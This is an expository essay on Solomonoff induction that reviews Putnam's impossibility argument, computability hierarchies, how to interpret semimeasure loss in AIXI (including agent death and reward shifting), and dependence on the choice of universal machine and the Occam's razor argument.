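Carnap accepted the proof and gave up the learning condition. He said he would consider only "laws of finite span", in which the probability of a symbol depends on a fixed number of immediately preceding symbols. This restriction excludes a law about prime-numbered positions but allows the alternating sequence, since each bit depends only on the previous one. Laplace's rule is therefore too weak even by Carnap's standard. Carnap knew that his inductive logic would eventually have to account for the order of symbols. His position is at least consistent, because a computable mixture of counting rules can predict well under every law of finite span.

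Putnam thought that only methods like Carnap's had this defect. He contrasted them with the hypothetico-deductive method, in which scientists propose hypotheses over time and predict with the earliest one that still fits the data. If someone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, the method will eventually settle on it, since the data will refute the false hypotheses ahead of it.

In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg follows Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour in rejecting this contrast. The method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses. No program can list all the computable sequences, so a supply that eventually includes them all must be uncomputable. A Bayesian given the same supply could also meet the learning condition. If we instead count the way scientists think up hypotheses as part of the method, the method is again a fixed rule for turning data into predictions.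 Putnam's proof then applies to it, so either science cannot learn some computable patterns or science is itself uncomputable.

Sterkenburg finds both options dubious. I think the first is quite easy to accept, because the proof supplies only one sequence that science would fail to predict, and something would have to simulate the whole of science and contradict its predictions at every step to produce it.

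Once we require computability, the hypothetico-deductive method may be weaker than the Bayesian one. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* studies a version of the hypothetico-deductive method called learning by enumeration, where the learner goes through a list of hypotheses in a fixed order and uses the first that fits. Building on work from the 1970s, it shows that some computable learners can predict classes of computable sequences that no computable learner of this type can. If some computable learner can predict a class, some computable Bayesian can too. The drawback of this generality is that computable Bayesians can't in general become highly confident in their predictions, however much data they see, or build all their background knowledge into their priors.

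### A class that contains its own universal member

Solomonoff and Levin kept the learning condition and weakened the computability condition. Their approach has a simpler counterpart in the theory of functions on whole numbers.

A total function gives an answer for every input. Suppose a program could list all the total computable functions as $f_1, f_2, \ldots$. Then the function

$$g(k) = f_k(k) + 1$$

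would also be total and computable. But it differs from $f_1$ at input 1, from $f_2$ at input 2, and so on, so it isn't on the list. No such program can exist.

Diagonalization leads to no contradiction if we allow partial functions, which give no answer when their machine runs forever. A program can list all of these by listing the descriptions of Turing machines, without checking which machines halt. If $\varphi_k$ is the function that machine $k$ computes, we can again define $g(k)=\varphi_k(k)+1$. Some machine $m$ computes $g$, and it never halts on input $m$, because halting would give $\varphi_m(m)=\varphi_m(m)+1$. The class also contains a universal machine that can run every other member.

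The step from measures to semimeasures does the same for probabilities. No program can list exactly the computable measures, but one can list the lower semicomputable semimeasures. The mixture over this list is itself lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class whose members it dominates. (What a semimeasure's missing probability might mean is the subject of the next section.)

Putnam's construction doesn't work directly on this mixture. To choose the next bit, a program has to know which of the two continuations has the lower probability. It can only compute estimates that rise toward the true probabilities, so the continuation with the lower estimate now may have the higher one later.

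If all methods were lower semicomputable, this would provide what the optimality reading requires, a best method that is also one of the candidates. Sterkenburg considers this the most promising defence of Solomonoff's proposal.

### Why the escape fails for predictions

A forecaster needs the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, and estimates of it can fall as well as rise. Suppose an algorithm has so far found 0.10 for the numerator and 0.20 for the denominator, which gives an estimate of 0.5. If it later finds more programs that print $x$ followed by a 0, the denominator may rise to 0.40, which lowers the estimate to 0.25.

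This alone doesn't rule out some other way of approximating the ratio from below. Leike and Hutter ruled that out using the sequences described earlier, in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it. If the predictions were lower semicomputable, one could build a lower semicomputable semimeasure that uses them for the odd-numbered bits and assigns probability 1 to each copied bit. The Solomonoff prior would dominate this semimeasure, so the product of the predictor's probabilities for the copied bits would stay above some positive constant. This is possible only if those probabilities converge to 1, but Lattimore and colleagues had constructed a sequence on which they don't.

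Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose a program could approximate the predictor's probabilities from below. The program searches for a run of 1s after which the predictor gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. It has to check runs of many lengths in parallel, because it might wait forever on any one of them. The search will succeed, since an endless run of 1s is computable and the predictor learns it. The program then writes a 0 after the run it found, starts a new run of 1s, and searches again for where to write the next 0.

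The resulting sequence is computable, because every search ends. But the predictor gives each of the infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, so it loses more than one bit on each. This contradicts the regret bound, which requires its total loss on a computable sequence to be finite.

The proof is essentially Putnam's. His original computability condition was weaker than the usual textbook one, requiring only that, after any data, one could compute some number of further 1s that would raise the probability of the next 1 above 1/2. Any predictor that learned every computable pattern and that a program could approximate from below would satisfy this condition. The argument that Solomonoff and Levin seemed to have escaped therefore applies to their predictor's predictions.

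### The same problem at every level

The predictions are still limit-computable, so one could widen the pool again to include every limit-computable predictor, but the Solomonoff predictor would no longer be optimal. The list of halting answers from the previous section is limit-computable, so the wider pool includes a predictor that gives it probability 1. That predictor has no loss on the list, while the Solomonoff predictor's loss grows without limit.

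No other limit-computable predictor is optimal in this pool either. The limit-computable functions are exactly those that a Turing machine can compute with an oracle for the halting problem. Such a machine can run Putnam's construction against any limit-computable predictor. The resulting sequence is also limit-computable, so some member of the pool predicts it perfectly.

One can also consider predictors that a machine with a halting oracle can only approximate from below, then move to a stronger oracle that solves the halting problem for those machines, and so on. These levels form the arithmetical hierarchy. Sterkenburg points out that the proofs for computable predictors and for those approximable from below carry over to every level, so no level contains a predictor that is optimal among those at that level.

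### A compromise or an impossibility

Sterkenburg concludes in *Universal Prediction* that "Putnam was right" and that neither the Solomonoff predictor nor anything else is a universal prediction method. The Solomonoff predictor is optimal among predictors based on lower semicomputable semimeasures, but he sees no reason to think that these are all the possible methods. A forecaster who tried to use one of these predictors would have to decide at each step when to stop improving the estimate. If a program makes that decision, the resulting predictor is computable, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If no program can make the decision, it is hard to call the procedure a method.

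One could defend the definition as the best available compromise, because the predictor learns every computable pattern and its predictions are at least limit-computable. Sterkenburg answers that one could equally call the definition unsatisfactory on both counts, because it doesn't meet the computability condition and its class of hypotheses is larger than the learning condition requires. A compromise isn't enough if both conditions are requirements.

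Solomonoff thought that a method must be uncomputable to be complete, meaning able to discover any regularity that a program can describe. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka had already remarked in 1965 that an optimal inductive strategy, if there is one, can't be computable. On this view, Putnam discovered a property that any ideal method must have, so it isn't an objection to one ideal method in particular.

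Putnam's proof leaves the convergence theorem intact as a statement about an ideal predictor, but it weakens the answer to Hume that the optimality reading was meant to provide. Reichenbach's blind man uses his stick because it is the best means he has. The regret bound shows that no computable method would do much better than the Solomonoff predictor, but that predictor is incomputable, so the bound doesn't give him a method he can use.

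Given Solomonoff's reply, Sterkenburg asks why someone who no longer insists on computability wouldn't mix the computable measures instead of the semimeasures. That mixture is simpler, it corresponds to a more natural assumption about the data, and its probabilities always sum to one.

A mixture of computable predictors needn't be harder to approximate than the Solomonoff predictor. A machine with a halting oracle can go through all programs and use each one as a predictor for as long as it outputs a prediction for every string of the current length. If a program would fail on some string, the machine replaces it with a fair coin from that length on. Every predictor on the resulting list is computable, and the list includes all computable predictors whose probabilities are exact fractions, which can approximate the rest as closely as necessary. The mixture of these predictors is limit-computable,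 as is the Solomonoff predictor. Solomonoff's predictions are therefore no closer to being computable than the mixture's, so the defence of his definition as the best compromise has to rest on the prior, which a program can approximate from below.

### What computable forecasters can learn

Statisticians reached a similar result while studying calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. In 1985 David Oakes showed that no forecasting system is calibrated on every possible sequence. On the sequence 101010…, for example, Laplace's rule gives a 1 a probability of exactly one half at every other step, and at those steps the next digit is always 1.

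Philip Dawid, commenting on Oakes's paper, concluded that "[t]here is no universal algorithm" for induction. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, also reports Dawid's observation that a forecasting system for a whole family of distributions is necessarily more complex than a system for any one of them. This holds even for the predictions of the lower semicomputable semimeasures, which looked like an exception because their mixture belongs to the same class. Schervish, in the same debate, suggested that we see the world through "the rose-colored glasses of computable forecasting systems". If so, we may be badly placed to recognise the sequences that would expose a forecaster's failure.

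Each sequence so far was built to defeat one particular forecaster. Legg cites a stronger result by Vladimir V'yugin, who found an efficient randomised procedure whose output, with high probability, no computable forecasting system can predict.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves for several versions of the prediction problem that every method, computable or not, fails on incomparably more sequences than it succeeds on. For example, suppose a method names a definite next bit and counts as successful if it eventually stops making mistakes. After the last mistake, the method's own predictions fix the rest of the sequence. For each finite beginning, there is therefore at most one sequence on which the method makes no further mistakes, so it succeeds on only countably many of the uncountably many sequences. Belot also shows that for every method, some rival succeeds on a sequence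 where that method fails.

Legg's own results concern how complex a computable predictor has to be. His predictors also name a definite bit and must meet the same standard of success. A predictor's program and a short instruction to output the opposite of each prediction are enough to generate a sequence that defeats the predictor, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ bits must therefore have a complexity of at least about $n$ bits.

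For any $n$, there is a computable predictor that eventually predicts correctly on every infinite sequence printed by a program of up to $n$ bits. Suppose we know how many programs of up to $n$ bits print an infinite sequence. We can run all the programs in parallel until that many have printed enough bits, then predict with one that matches the data. Eventually only the programs with infinite output will have printed enough, and the data will have ruled out the wrong ones. The count is the only extra information needed. For $n=1000$ the predictor needs about 1,021 bits, plus a constant.

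Beyond some level of complexity $n$, nobody can prove that a given predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. Suppose a program searches through all the proofs in some formal system until it finds a proof that some predictor can do this, and then prints that predictor. The search program needs only the rules of the system and the number $n$, so for large $n$ it is much shorter than $n$ bits. The predictor it prints would then have a complexity far below $n$, which Legg's earlier result rules out. So if the system is consistent, the search never finds a proof. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine, this limit applies once $n$ is on the order of 1,000. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

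These results don't take into account how long a sequence takes to compute, which matters a great deal for what they imply about real data. A simple predictor can learn every sequence for which some program prints the first $n$ bits in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all large enough $n$. After seeing $n$ bits, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and follows the first one that matches the data. Any sequence that defeats this predictor must therefore take at least $2^n$ steps to compute for infinitely many $n$. For 300 bits, $2^n$ is about $10^{90}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no ordinary computer could go on producing such a sequence.

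This gives Carnap's side some support. A method could fail Putnam's learning condition and still learn every computable sequence that a real machine could generate. But the predictor takes even longer to compute than the sequences it learns, so it would be useless in practice. Legg suggests limiting the resources of both the source and the predictor, and studying how quickly the predictor learns as well as whether it learns, but he expects this to be much harder to analyse.

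## What the missing probability in a semimeasure means

Solomonoff induction uses semimeasures so that its class of hypotheses can contain a universal member. As a result, the Solomonoff predictor's probabilities for a 0 and a 1 always add up to less than one, and it isn't obvious what the remainder represents. A forecaster can often ignore the question, but for an agent like AIXI the answer can determine which action is best.

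### How probability goes missing

Probability goes missing at a string when some programs print that string and then nothing more. Bienvenu, Hölzl and colleagues (2017) state the general rule that a procedure defines a computable measure if it produces infinite output with probability 1, and only a semimeasure if that probability is lower.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define the semimeasure loss of $\nu$ at a string $x$ as the probability that neither continuation inherits:

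$$L_\nu(x)=\nu(x)-\nu(x0)-\nu(x1).$$

Campbell's *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability* gives an example in which the string 010 has probability 0.6, 0100 has 0.3 and 0101 has 0.1. The two continuations sum to 0.4, so 0.2 is lost. After 010, the next bit is therefore 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/6, and the remaining 1/3 is missing.

The Solomonoff prior loses some probability after every string, because the random input might begin with a program that prints exactly that string and stops. Removing such programs from the mixture would prevent this loss, but no algorithm can determine which programs define proper measures.

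*Predictability and Randomness* (Schubert 2024, written in 1977) proves that if a program can approximate a proper measure from below, the measure is computable. Suppose the program can compute the probability of $x$. Subtracting the rising estimates for $x1$ from that probability gives falling estimates for $x0$. The program also has rising estimates for $x0$, so it can compute the value to any precision. The empty string has probability 1, and the argument extends from there to every longer string. Since no computable measure is universal, a universal mixture that a program can approximate from below must have missing probability, however it is constructed.

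### A formal by-product

Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as primarily a formal necessity. He thinks the most natural interpretation is that a monotone machine with random input generates the data. But that machine might stop, and the original problem was to predict a sequence that never ends. He also finds it unclear what it would mean for a predictor to converge to the predictions of a semimeasure.

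This view is enough for someone who only wants the regret bound, which doesn't depend on any interpretation. But the missing probability has effects that are hard to dismiss, such as the failure to learn copied bits. Wyeth and Hutter point out that it also matters to anyone who wants to give AIXI a goal other than reward. The agent then needs a value for every possible history, but some of its hypotheses predict only the beginning of one, so the designer must choose how to value incomplete histories.

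### A chance that the data end

Campbell argues that the missing probability is useful. He imagines a black box that stamps 0s and 1s on a tape. An observer who doesn't know what is inside should consider that the box may stamp another 0, another 1, or nothing more. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Chris Wallace, a process prints data about the stable isotopes in order of atomic weight and stops after lead-208, the last one. A good predictor should be able to anticipate that the process will stop there.

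Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure that gives the empty string probability 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences. The probability missing from the semimeasure at $x$ is the probability, under that distribution, that the whole sequence is $x$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the same interpretation.

Campbell's main argument is that the Solomonoff prior dominates all computable semimeasures, including the probabilities they give to stopping, so it should also predict well when the source can stop. He adds that the second law of thermodynamics makes it likely that every real source will stop eventually.

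However, dominance guarantees little about the ending. If a program of 100 bits specifies the data and where they stop, the predictor's total loss, including its loss on the ending, is at most about 100 bits. But the data end only once, so the predictor could give the ending a probability of about $2^{-100}$ and incur almost all of that loss there.

Sterkenburg asks why the data couldn't encode their own ending. A source that had finished could print a third symbol forever, and a proper measure could describe that source. But some programs would still stop without ever printing the third symbol, so the new mixture would also have missing probability. That missing probability could no longer represent the chance that the data end, because the third symbol would already record the ending.

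### Death and the sign of the rewards

If the data end, an agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) call this death in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They prove that each policy's value stays the same if the environment, instead of stopping, sends a special "death" observation with a reward of 0 forever, since in both cases nothing more is added to the agent's total reward.

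This value of zero for death, which nobody chose, can determine what the agent does. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either continue for a reward of 0.3 per step or take an action that certainly kills it. The agent will continue. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, continuing gives −0.7 per step while death still gives 0, so the agent chooses to die. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, because all policies lose the same amount, but here a policy that leads to an early death avoids part of the subtraction.

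Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this as a safety mechanism, because an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable of it. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge.

AIXI doesn't know its environment and has to estimate the risk of death. Suppose it gives equal weight to two environments that are identical except that one kills it with probability 10 per cent at every step. After it survives 50 steps, the dangerous environment has $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 per cent, of the safe one's weight. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk tends to zero along the history it experiences, even if the true risk does not.

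An agent that survives is correct, by Bayesian reasoning, to become more confident that its environment is safe, since survival is more likely in a safe environment. But it can never observe its own death, the one event that would count in favour of a dangerous environment. It may still believe that actions it has never tried are fatal. If it always avoids a cliff, for example, it learns nothing from its survival about what would happen if it jumped.

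The theorem also weakens Campbell's argument. If a source has a 10 per cent chance of stopping at each step but happens to keep going, the Solomonoff predictor's probability that it will stop still goes to zero.

There are further reasons to doubt that the loss measures the risk of death. *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, an informal account of the research behind Wyeth and Hutter's paper, notes that the predictor gives endings a high probability mainly after strings with short descriptions, most of which have nothing to do with an agent's destruction. AIXI could also predict that its hardware will be destroyed without predicting that its data will end. It might predict an endless series of blank observations, as if from a broken camera.

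### Normalisation

Solomonoff wanted probabilities that add up to one. His normalisation keeps the ratio between the two predictions, so the 1/2 and 1/6 in Campbell's example become 3/4 and 1/4. Normalisation never lowers the probability of a string, so the prior still dominates every computable measure and the convergence theorem still holds. The best evidence for this approach is that the normalised predictor also learns copied bits.

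Normalising the prior makes it less computable. By Schubert's theorem, a program can't approximate the normalised prior from below, so it is only limit-computable. Sterkenburg asks why someone willing to accept a limit-computable prior wouldn't mix all the limit-computable measures instead.

Campbell adds that there are several ways to normalise and no compelling reason to choose one over the others. The choice can change the prediction. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. The first assigns probability 0.2 to a 1 and otherwise stops, and the second assigns 0.5 to each bit. The mixture assigns 0.35 to a 1 and 0.25 to a 0, so normalising it raises the probability of a 1 to about 0.58. Normalising each hypothesis before averaging raises it to 0.75. Campbell also cites a result by the logician Robert Solovay that every method of normalisation changes the relative probabilities along some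 sequence by an unlimited factor.

### Ignorance about what comes next

Wyeth and Hutter propose that the missing probability represents ignorance. On this view, a program that stops has failed to make a prediction, but the world may continue. This fits the optimality reading, in which the hypotheses are predictors and none has to be true. Interpreting the missing probability as the chance that the data end fits the reliability reading instead.

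A semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, known as a credal set. Each distribution divides the missing probability at $x$ differently among the continuations of $x$. If no probability is missing at shorter strings, the probability of a 0 after 010 lies between 1/2 and 5/6.

Schubert had already considered treating a semimeasure's values as lower bounds on the true probabilities, and he worked out the tightest bounds this implies for predictions. A program can approximate the lower bound from below and the upper bound from above, so its estimated range may be too wide but never excludes a possible value. Without this interpretation, the estimated predictions can rise or fall as the program runs.

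The bounds may stay wide, though, because probability that went missing early on might belong to any later continuation. For example, on an endless run of 1s, the Solomonoff prior's lower bound on the probability of another 1 never approaches 1, although every distribution in the set assigns another 1 a probability that does approach 1.

To make decisions with a credal set, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a form of average that doesn't require probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a bet after 010 pays 3 if the next bit is 0 and 1 if it is 1. The bet pays at least 1 either way, which contributes 1 to its value. It pays an extra 2 if the next bit is 0, which has a guaranteed probability of 1/2, so this adds another 1, for a total of 2. Giving all the missing probability to the worse outcome and taking the ordinary average produces the same answer, $3\times\tfrac12+1\times\tfrac12=2$.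 For semimeasures like these and bounded payoffs, the Choquet integral equals the lowest average that any distribution in the credal set gives.

AIXI's standard value function multiplies each reward by a discount factor and by the probability of the history up to that point, then adds the results. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this sum equals the Choquet integral of the total discounted reward if the lowest possible reward is 0. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death.

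In one of their examples, a safe action pays 1 and a risky action pays 2, but the risky action ends the interaction half the time, before the agent receives the reward. The first reward is multiplied by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\cdots=1$. Let $V$ be the standard value of always choosing the risky one. Half the time it earns nothing. Otherwise it earns $2\times\tfrac12=1$ and faces the same situation again, with later rewards worth half as much:

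$$V=\tfrac12\left(1+\tfrac12V\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\tfrac23.$$

The safe policy is better. However, 0 isn't a possible reward in this example, so the Choquet integral gives a different answer. The worst continuation is a reward of 1 forever, which is worth 1 from the start. The equation becomes $V=\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12(1+\tfrac12V)$, so $V=\tfrac43$, and the risky policy is better.

The table also shows what happens if 0 becomes a possible reward, and if the designer subtracts 3 from both rewards.

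| Possible rewards | Safe policy | Risky policy, if missing probability means death | Risky policy, if it means ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| −2, −1 | −2 | −1/3 | −5/3 |

Subtracting 3 from every reward reverses the agent's preference if missing probability means death. It doesn't if missing probability means ignorance, because the worst possible continuation also gets worse by 3. But a pessimistic agent's preference can depend on a reward that neither policy ever yields. Making a reward of 0 possible lowers the risky policy's value from 4/3 to 2/3.

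The Choquet integral also has an advantage in computability. Wyeth and Hutter allow any nonnegative utility function on infinite histories that a program can approximate from below and that is continuous, meaning roughly that a long enough initial history nearly determines its value. Under these conditions, if a program can approximate the agent's probabilities from below, a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. Without continuity there may be no best policy. For example, if first pressing a button at step $t$ gives utility $1-1/t$, with no discounting, it is always better to wait one more step.

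This can fail if missing probability means death and the designer may assign any value to a finite history. The probability that a history ends exactly at $x$ is a difference between probabilities, so estimates of it can fall as well as rise. Some of these values can't be written as Choquet integrals. The practical gain is limited because the known method of approximating AIXI only requires limit-computable values.

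The main objection to this approach is its pessimism. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a normalisation with a better philosophical justification. In the discussion of *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, one commenter defended some pessimism because an agent can't optimise what it can't predict, so it will usually get worse results there than where it has control. The post gives a more technical argument. If a program can calculate how bad the worst continuation of any history would be, a short program can behave normally until some simple history has occurred and then produce the worst continuation. The Solomonoff prior therefore already gives this outcome considerable weight. But the same argument also gives weight to the best outcome if a program can calculate how good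 the best continuation would be.

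## The choice of universal machine and the preference for simplicity

Many of the results so far hold only up to a constant that depends on the chosen universal machine. This choice also determines how strongly the Solomonoff predictor favours one hypothesis over another before any data arrive. It therefore matters for the popular claim that the theory proves science is right to prefer simple hypotheses.

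### The invariance theorem

Any universal machine can imitate any other. Suppose that after reading a certain string of $c$ bits, machine $U$ behaves exactly like machine $V$. Putting that string in front of $V$'s shortest program for $x$ makes $U$ print $x$ too, so

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c.$$

The constant $c$ doesn't depend on $x$. The same argument with the machines exchanged gives a second constant, so the two complexities differ by at most the larger constant. Every program for $V$ becomes a program for $U$ that is $c$ bits longer, so $M_U(x)\ge 2^{-c}M_V(x)$.

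This is the invariance theorem. Solomonoff included it in a November 1960 report, and according to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Marvin Minsky mentioned it prominently in a survey the following April. Kolmogorov and Chaitin later found it independently.

If two machines are fixed in advance, the choice between them matters less as the data grow. If the larger constant is 1,000 bits, the complexities of a million-bit string differ by at most 0.001 bits per symbol, and this difference approaches zero as the string gets longer. But someone who has already seen the data can choose a machine that gives them a short description.

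Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example, in which a string $s$ records the results of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, $s$ almost certainly has no short program, and its probability is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine prints $s$ when its input is 0 and, when its input begins with 1, runs the ordinary machine on the rest. This machine is still universal, because it can run all the ordinary machine's programs with one extra bit at the start, but it gives $s$ a probability above 1/2.

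The theorem also guarantees less about predictions than one might expect. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, inferred from it that the predictors of any two machines come to agree as the data grow. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg is more careful and notes that for each pair of predictors there are sequences on which they don't. Their total losses on any sequence stay within a constant of each other, but this allows them to go on disagreeing. If a computable measure generates the data, both converge to its probabilities, and so to each other, with probability 1. (Computable approximations can lose even this agreement, as the next section explains.)

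### Twenty bits of disagreement

Suppose that the shortest code for hypothesis A on machine $U$ has 100 bits, the shortest code for hypothesis B has 120, and machine $V$ is identical to $U$ except that these two codes are swapped. If we ignore longer codes for the same hypotheses, $U$'s prior gives A $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as much weight as B, and $V$'s prior reverses this ratio.

Let A be a fair coin, and suppose that B is true. Each observation multiplies the odds of B against A by the ratio of its probability under B to its probability under A. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio measures the evidence in bits. The forecaster who uses $U$ needs 20 bits of evidence to reach even odds and 27 bits to reach odds of 128 to 1 in favour of B.

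| Hypothesis B | Average evidence per observation | Observations to even odds | Observations to odds of 128 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bit is 1 | 1 bit | 20 | 27 |
| A coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.75 | 0.189 bits | about 106 | about 143 |
| A coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.51 | 0.00029 bits | about 69,300 | about 93,600 |

The forecaster who uses $V$ starts out favouring B and needs no correction. Evidence multiplies both forecasters' odds by the same factor, so their odds always differ by a factor of $2^{40}$. Once both are nearly certain of B, the difference barely affects their predictions. Their total losses never differ by more than 20 bits.

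The choice of machine matters most when the hypotheses have made the same predictions so far. Let A now be "every bit is 1" and B be "1s through step 1,000, then 0s". The first 1,000 observations don't favor either hypothesis. If these were the only two hypotheses, the forecaster who uses $U$ would give odds of a million to one that the next bit is 1, and the forecaster who uses $V$ would give the same odds that it is 0.

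The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about language in his "new riddle of induction". Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to conflicting predictions for emeralds first examined after that date. "Grue" looks contrived because we need a date to define it in terms of "green" and "blue", but someone whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

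### The search for a natural machine

The machine with $s$ built in seems unnatural, and Müller tried to make this intuition precise by looking at how hard machines are to imitate. The contrived machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one.

He therefore defined a random walk on the universal machines. After a machine reads its first bit, it treats the remaining input as some machine would, perhaps a different one. For at least one of the two possible bits, the resulting machine is again universal. The walk moves to that machine, or chooses between the two at random if both are universal. If the walk visited each machine with a stable long-run frequency, those frequencies could be used to weight an average of all the machines' priors, giving a prior that didn't depend on any particular machine.

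Müller proved that no such frequencies exist. He constructed an endless chain of universal machines in which the $i$th machine reads $i$ bits, turns into a fixed reference machine if they are all 0, and otherwise turns into the next machine in the chain. The probability of staying in the chain forever is

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac34\times\tfrac78\times\cdots\approx 0.289.$$

The walk can therefore wander off and never return, which rules out stable frequencies. Some smaller sets of machines have stable frequencies, such as sets in which one particular string always resets the machine to a reference machine. But someone has to choose the string and the reference machine.

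A more general obstacle is that there are many ways to encode the same thing as a string. A physicist recording the state of a gas can list the positions of the particles first or their velocities first. A program can translate between the two, so switching amounts to renaming the strings. If the probabilities must stay the same under every such renaming, each string must have the same probability as infinitely many others. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so every string must have probability zero.

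Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail for this reason. His theorems cover only his own construction, and his argument for the general conclusion is informal, though strong. A criterion for choosing the machine could avoid this argument by favouring some encodings from the start, such as those that a small physical device could read. But the criterion would then depend on knowledge of physics, and the prior was supposed to come before any such knowledge.

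### The machine as background knowledge

Solomonoff eventually stopped looking for an objective machine. Sterkenburg's 2016 paper quotes him as saying that he had for quite some time felt that the dependence on the machine was "a serious flaw in the concept". In his 2009 chapter, *Algorithmic Probability*, he discussed subjectivity as a property of the theory, alongside its completeness and incomputability. By then he saw the choice of machine as an unavoidable way of putting prior information into the prediction.

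Sterkenburg points out that Carnap had made a similar retreat. By 1952 he had replaced the single function of his 1950 book with a continuum of functions, indexed by a parameter $\lambda$ that someone has to choose. For bits, the probability of a 1 after $n$ ones in $t$ observations is $(n+\lambda/2)/(t+\lambda)$. Laplace's rule is the case $\lambda=2$. After 1110, Laplace's rule gives 0.67, while $\lambda=20$ gives 0.54.

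Solomonoff's reply makes sense in practice. A chemist could use a machine with short codes for common molecules, and would learn faster from chemical data. But if the chemist's knowledge comes from earlier observations, they could instead add those observations to the data and condition on them. They would still have to choose a machine for the longer string, and anything that choice adds beyond past data doesn't come from evidence. For an agent that acts on its predictions, a bad choice can do permanent harm, as a later section shows.

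### The argument for Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. As advice about convenience, it needs little defence. The difficult claim is that simpler hypotheses are more likely to lead to the truth. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity suggests that Solomonoff's theory proves something of this kind, namely that "compression is almost always the best strategy" in prediction. Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument as follows:

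1. The Solomonoff predictors, one for each universal machine, have a distinctive preference for simplicity, since they favour the continuation that makes the data more compressible.
2. These predictors are reliable in essentially every case.
3. Therefore, predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable in essentially every case.

The second step is the convergence theorem, and "essentially every case" means every case where the source is lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg's objection relies on the representation theorem of Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, by which feeding random bits to universal machines yields exactly the same priors as mixing all the lower semicomputable semimeasures. The first step can therefore be restated, without mentioning simplicity, as the claim that the Solomonoff predictors are the Bayesian mixtures that assume a lower semicomputable source. The second step then becomes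 the claim that these predictors are reliable if that assumption is true.

Restated this way, the argument shows only that predictors built on a certain assumption do well when the assumption is true. The same holds for Bayesian mixtures over any countable class. A mixture over only those computable measures whose shortest program exceeds a million bits would be reliable whenever one of them generated the data, but this would not vindicate a preference for complexity.

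Sterkenburg later extended the representation theorem beyond fair coin flips, as his 2026 chapter explains. The random input can follow any computable measure that gives every single infinite sequence probability zero, and the set of priors stays the same, provided that the machines' codes are compatible with the measure. Suppose each input bit is 1 with probability 0.9. A program of a hundred 1s then has probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000, while a program of ten 0s has probability 1 in 10 billion. The longer program has far more weight, but the set of predictors is the same and they are just as reliable. Their reliability comes from dominance, which doesn't depend on how one represents the prior.

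A preference for short descriptions does not distinguish these predictors from others. Any probability distribution corresponds to a code that uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a string of probability $p$, so every predictor favours strings that are short in some code. Calling a predictor biased towards simplicity is therefore informative only if one specifies the code.

Sterkenburg considers whether assuming a lower semicomputable source is a kind of simplicity assumption. A suitable machine can make any finite string simple, so the notion could only apply to infinite sequences, where it would mean that some lower semicomputable hypothesis keeps fitting the data. In this weak sense, every assumption is a simplicity assumption, because every assumption rules something out. He concludes that the characteristic element of Solomonoff's theory is computability, not simplicity.

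Even a successful argument would have concerned only whether predictions are true. If two programs always print the same data, their relative weights never change. One might run our laws of physics directly, while the other runs a different world in which a computer simulates our laws. The shorter program gets more weight, but no observation could show that it is the correct description.

### What can be said for simplicity

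One defence of the preference for simplicity is that a prior can't give infinitely many hypotheses the same positive weight. Only finitely many can have a weight above any given threshold. For example, at most a thousand can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. All programs beyond some length must therefore have very small weights. But a prior can still favour longer programs over shorter ones up to any finite length, including every length that people will ever deal with.

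*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* defines a hypothesis's weight as the probability that uniformly random code specifies it, instead of using the length of its shortest program. A preference for short codes then follows from indifference between random inputs. This makes the theory more elegant, but Sterkenburg's extended theorem still applies, because the uniform distribution is only one of many input distributions that would work.

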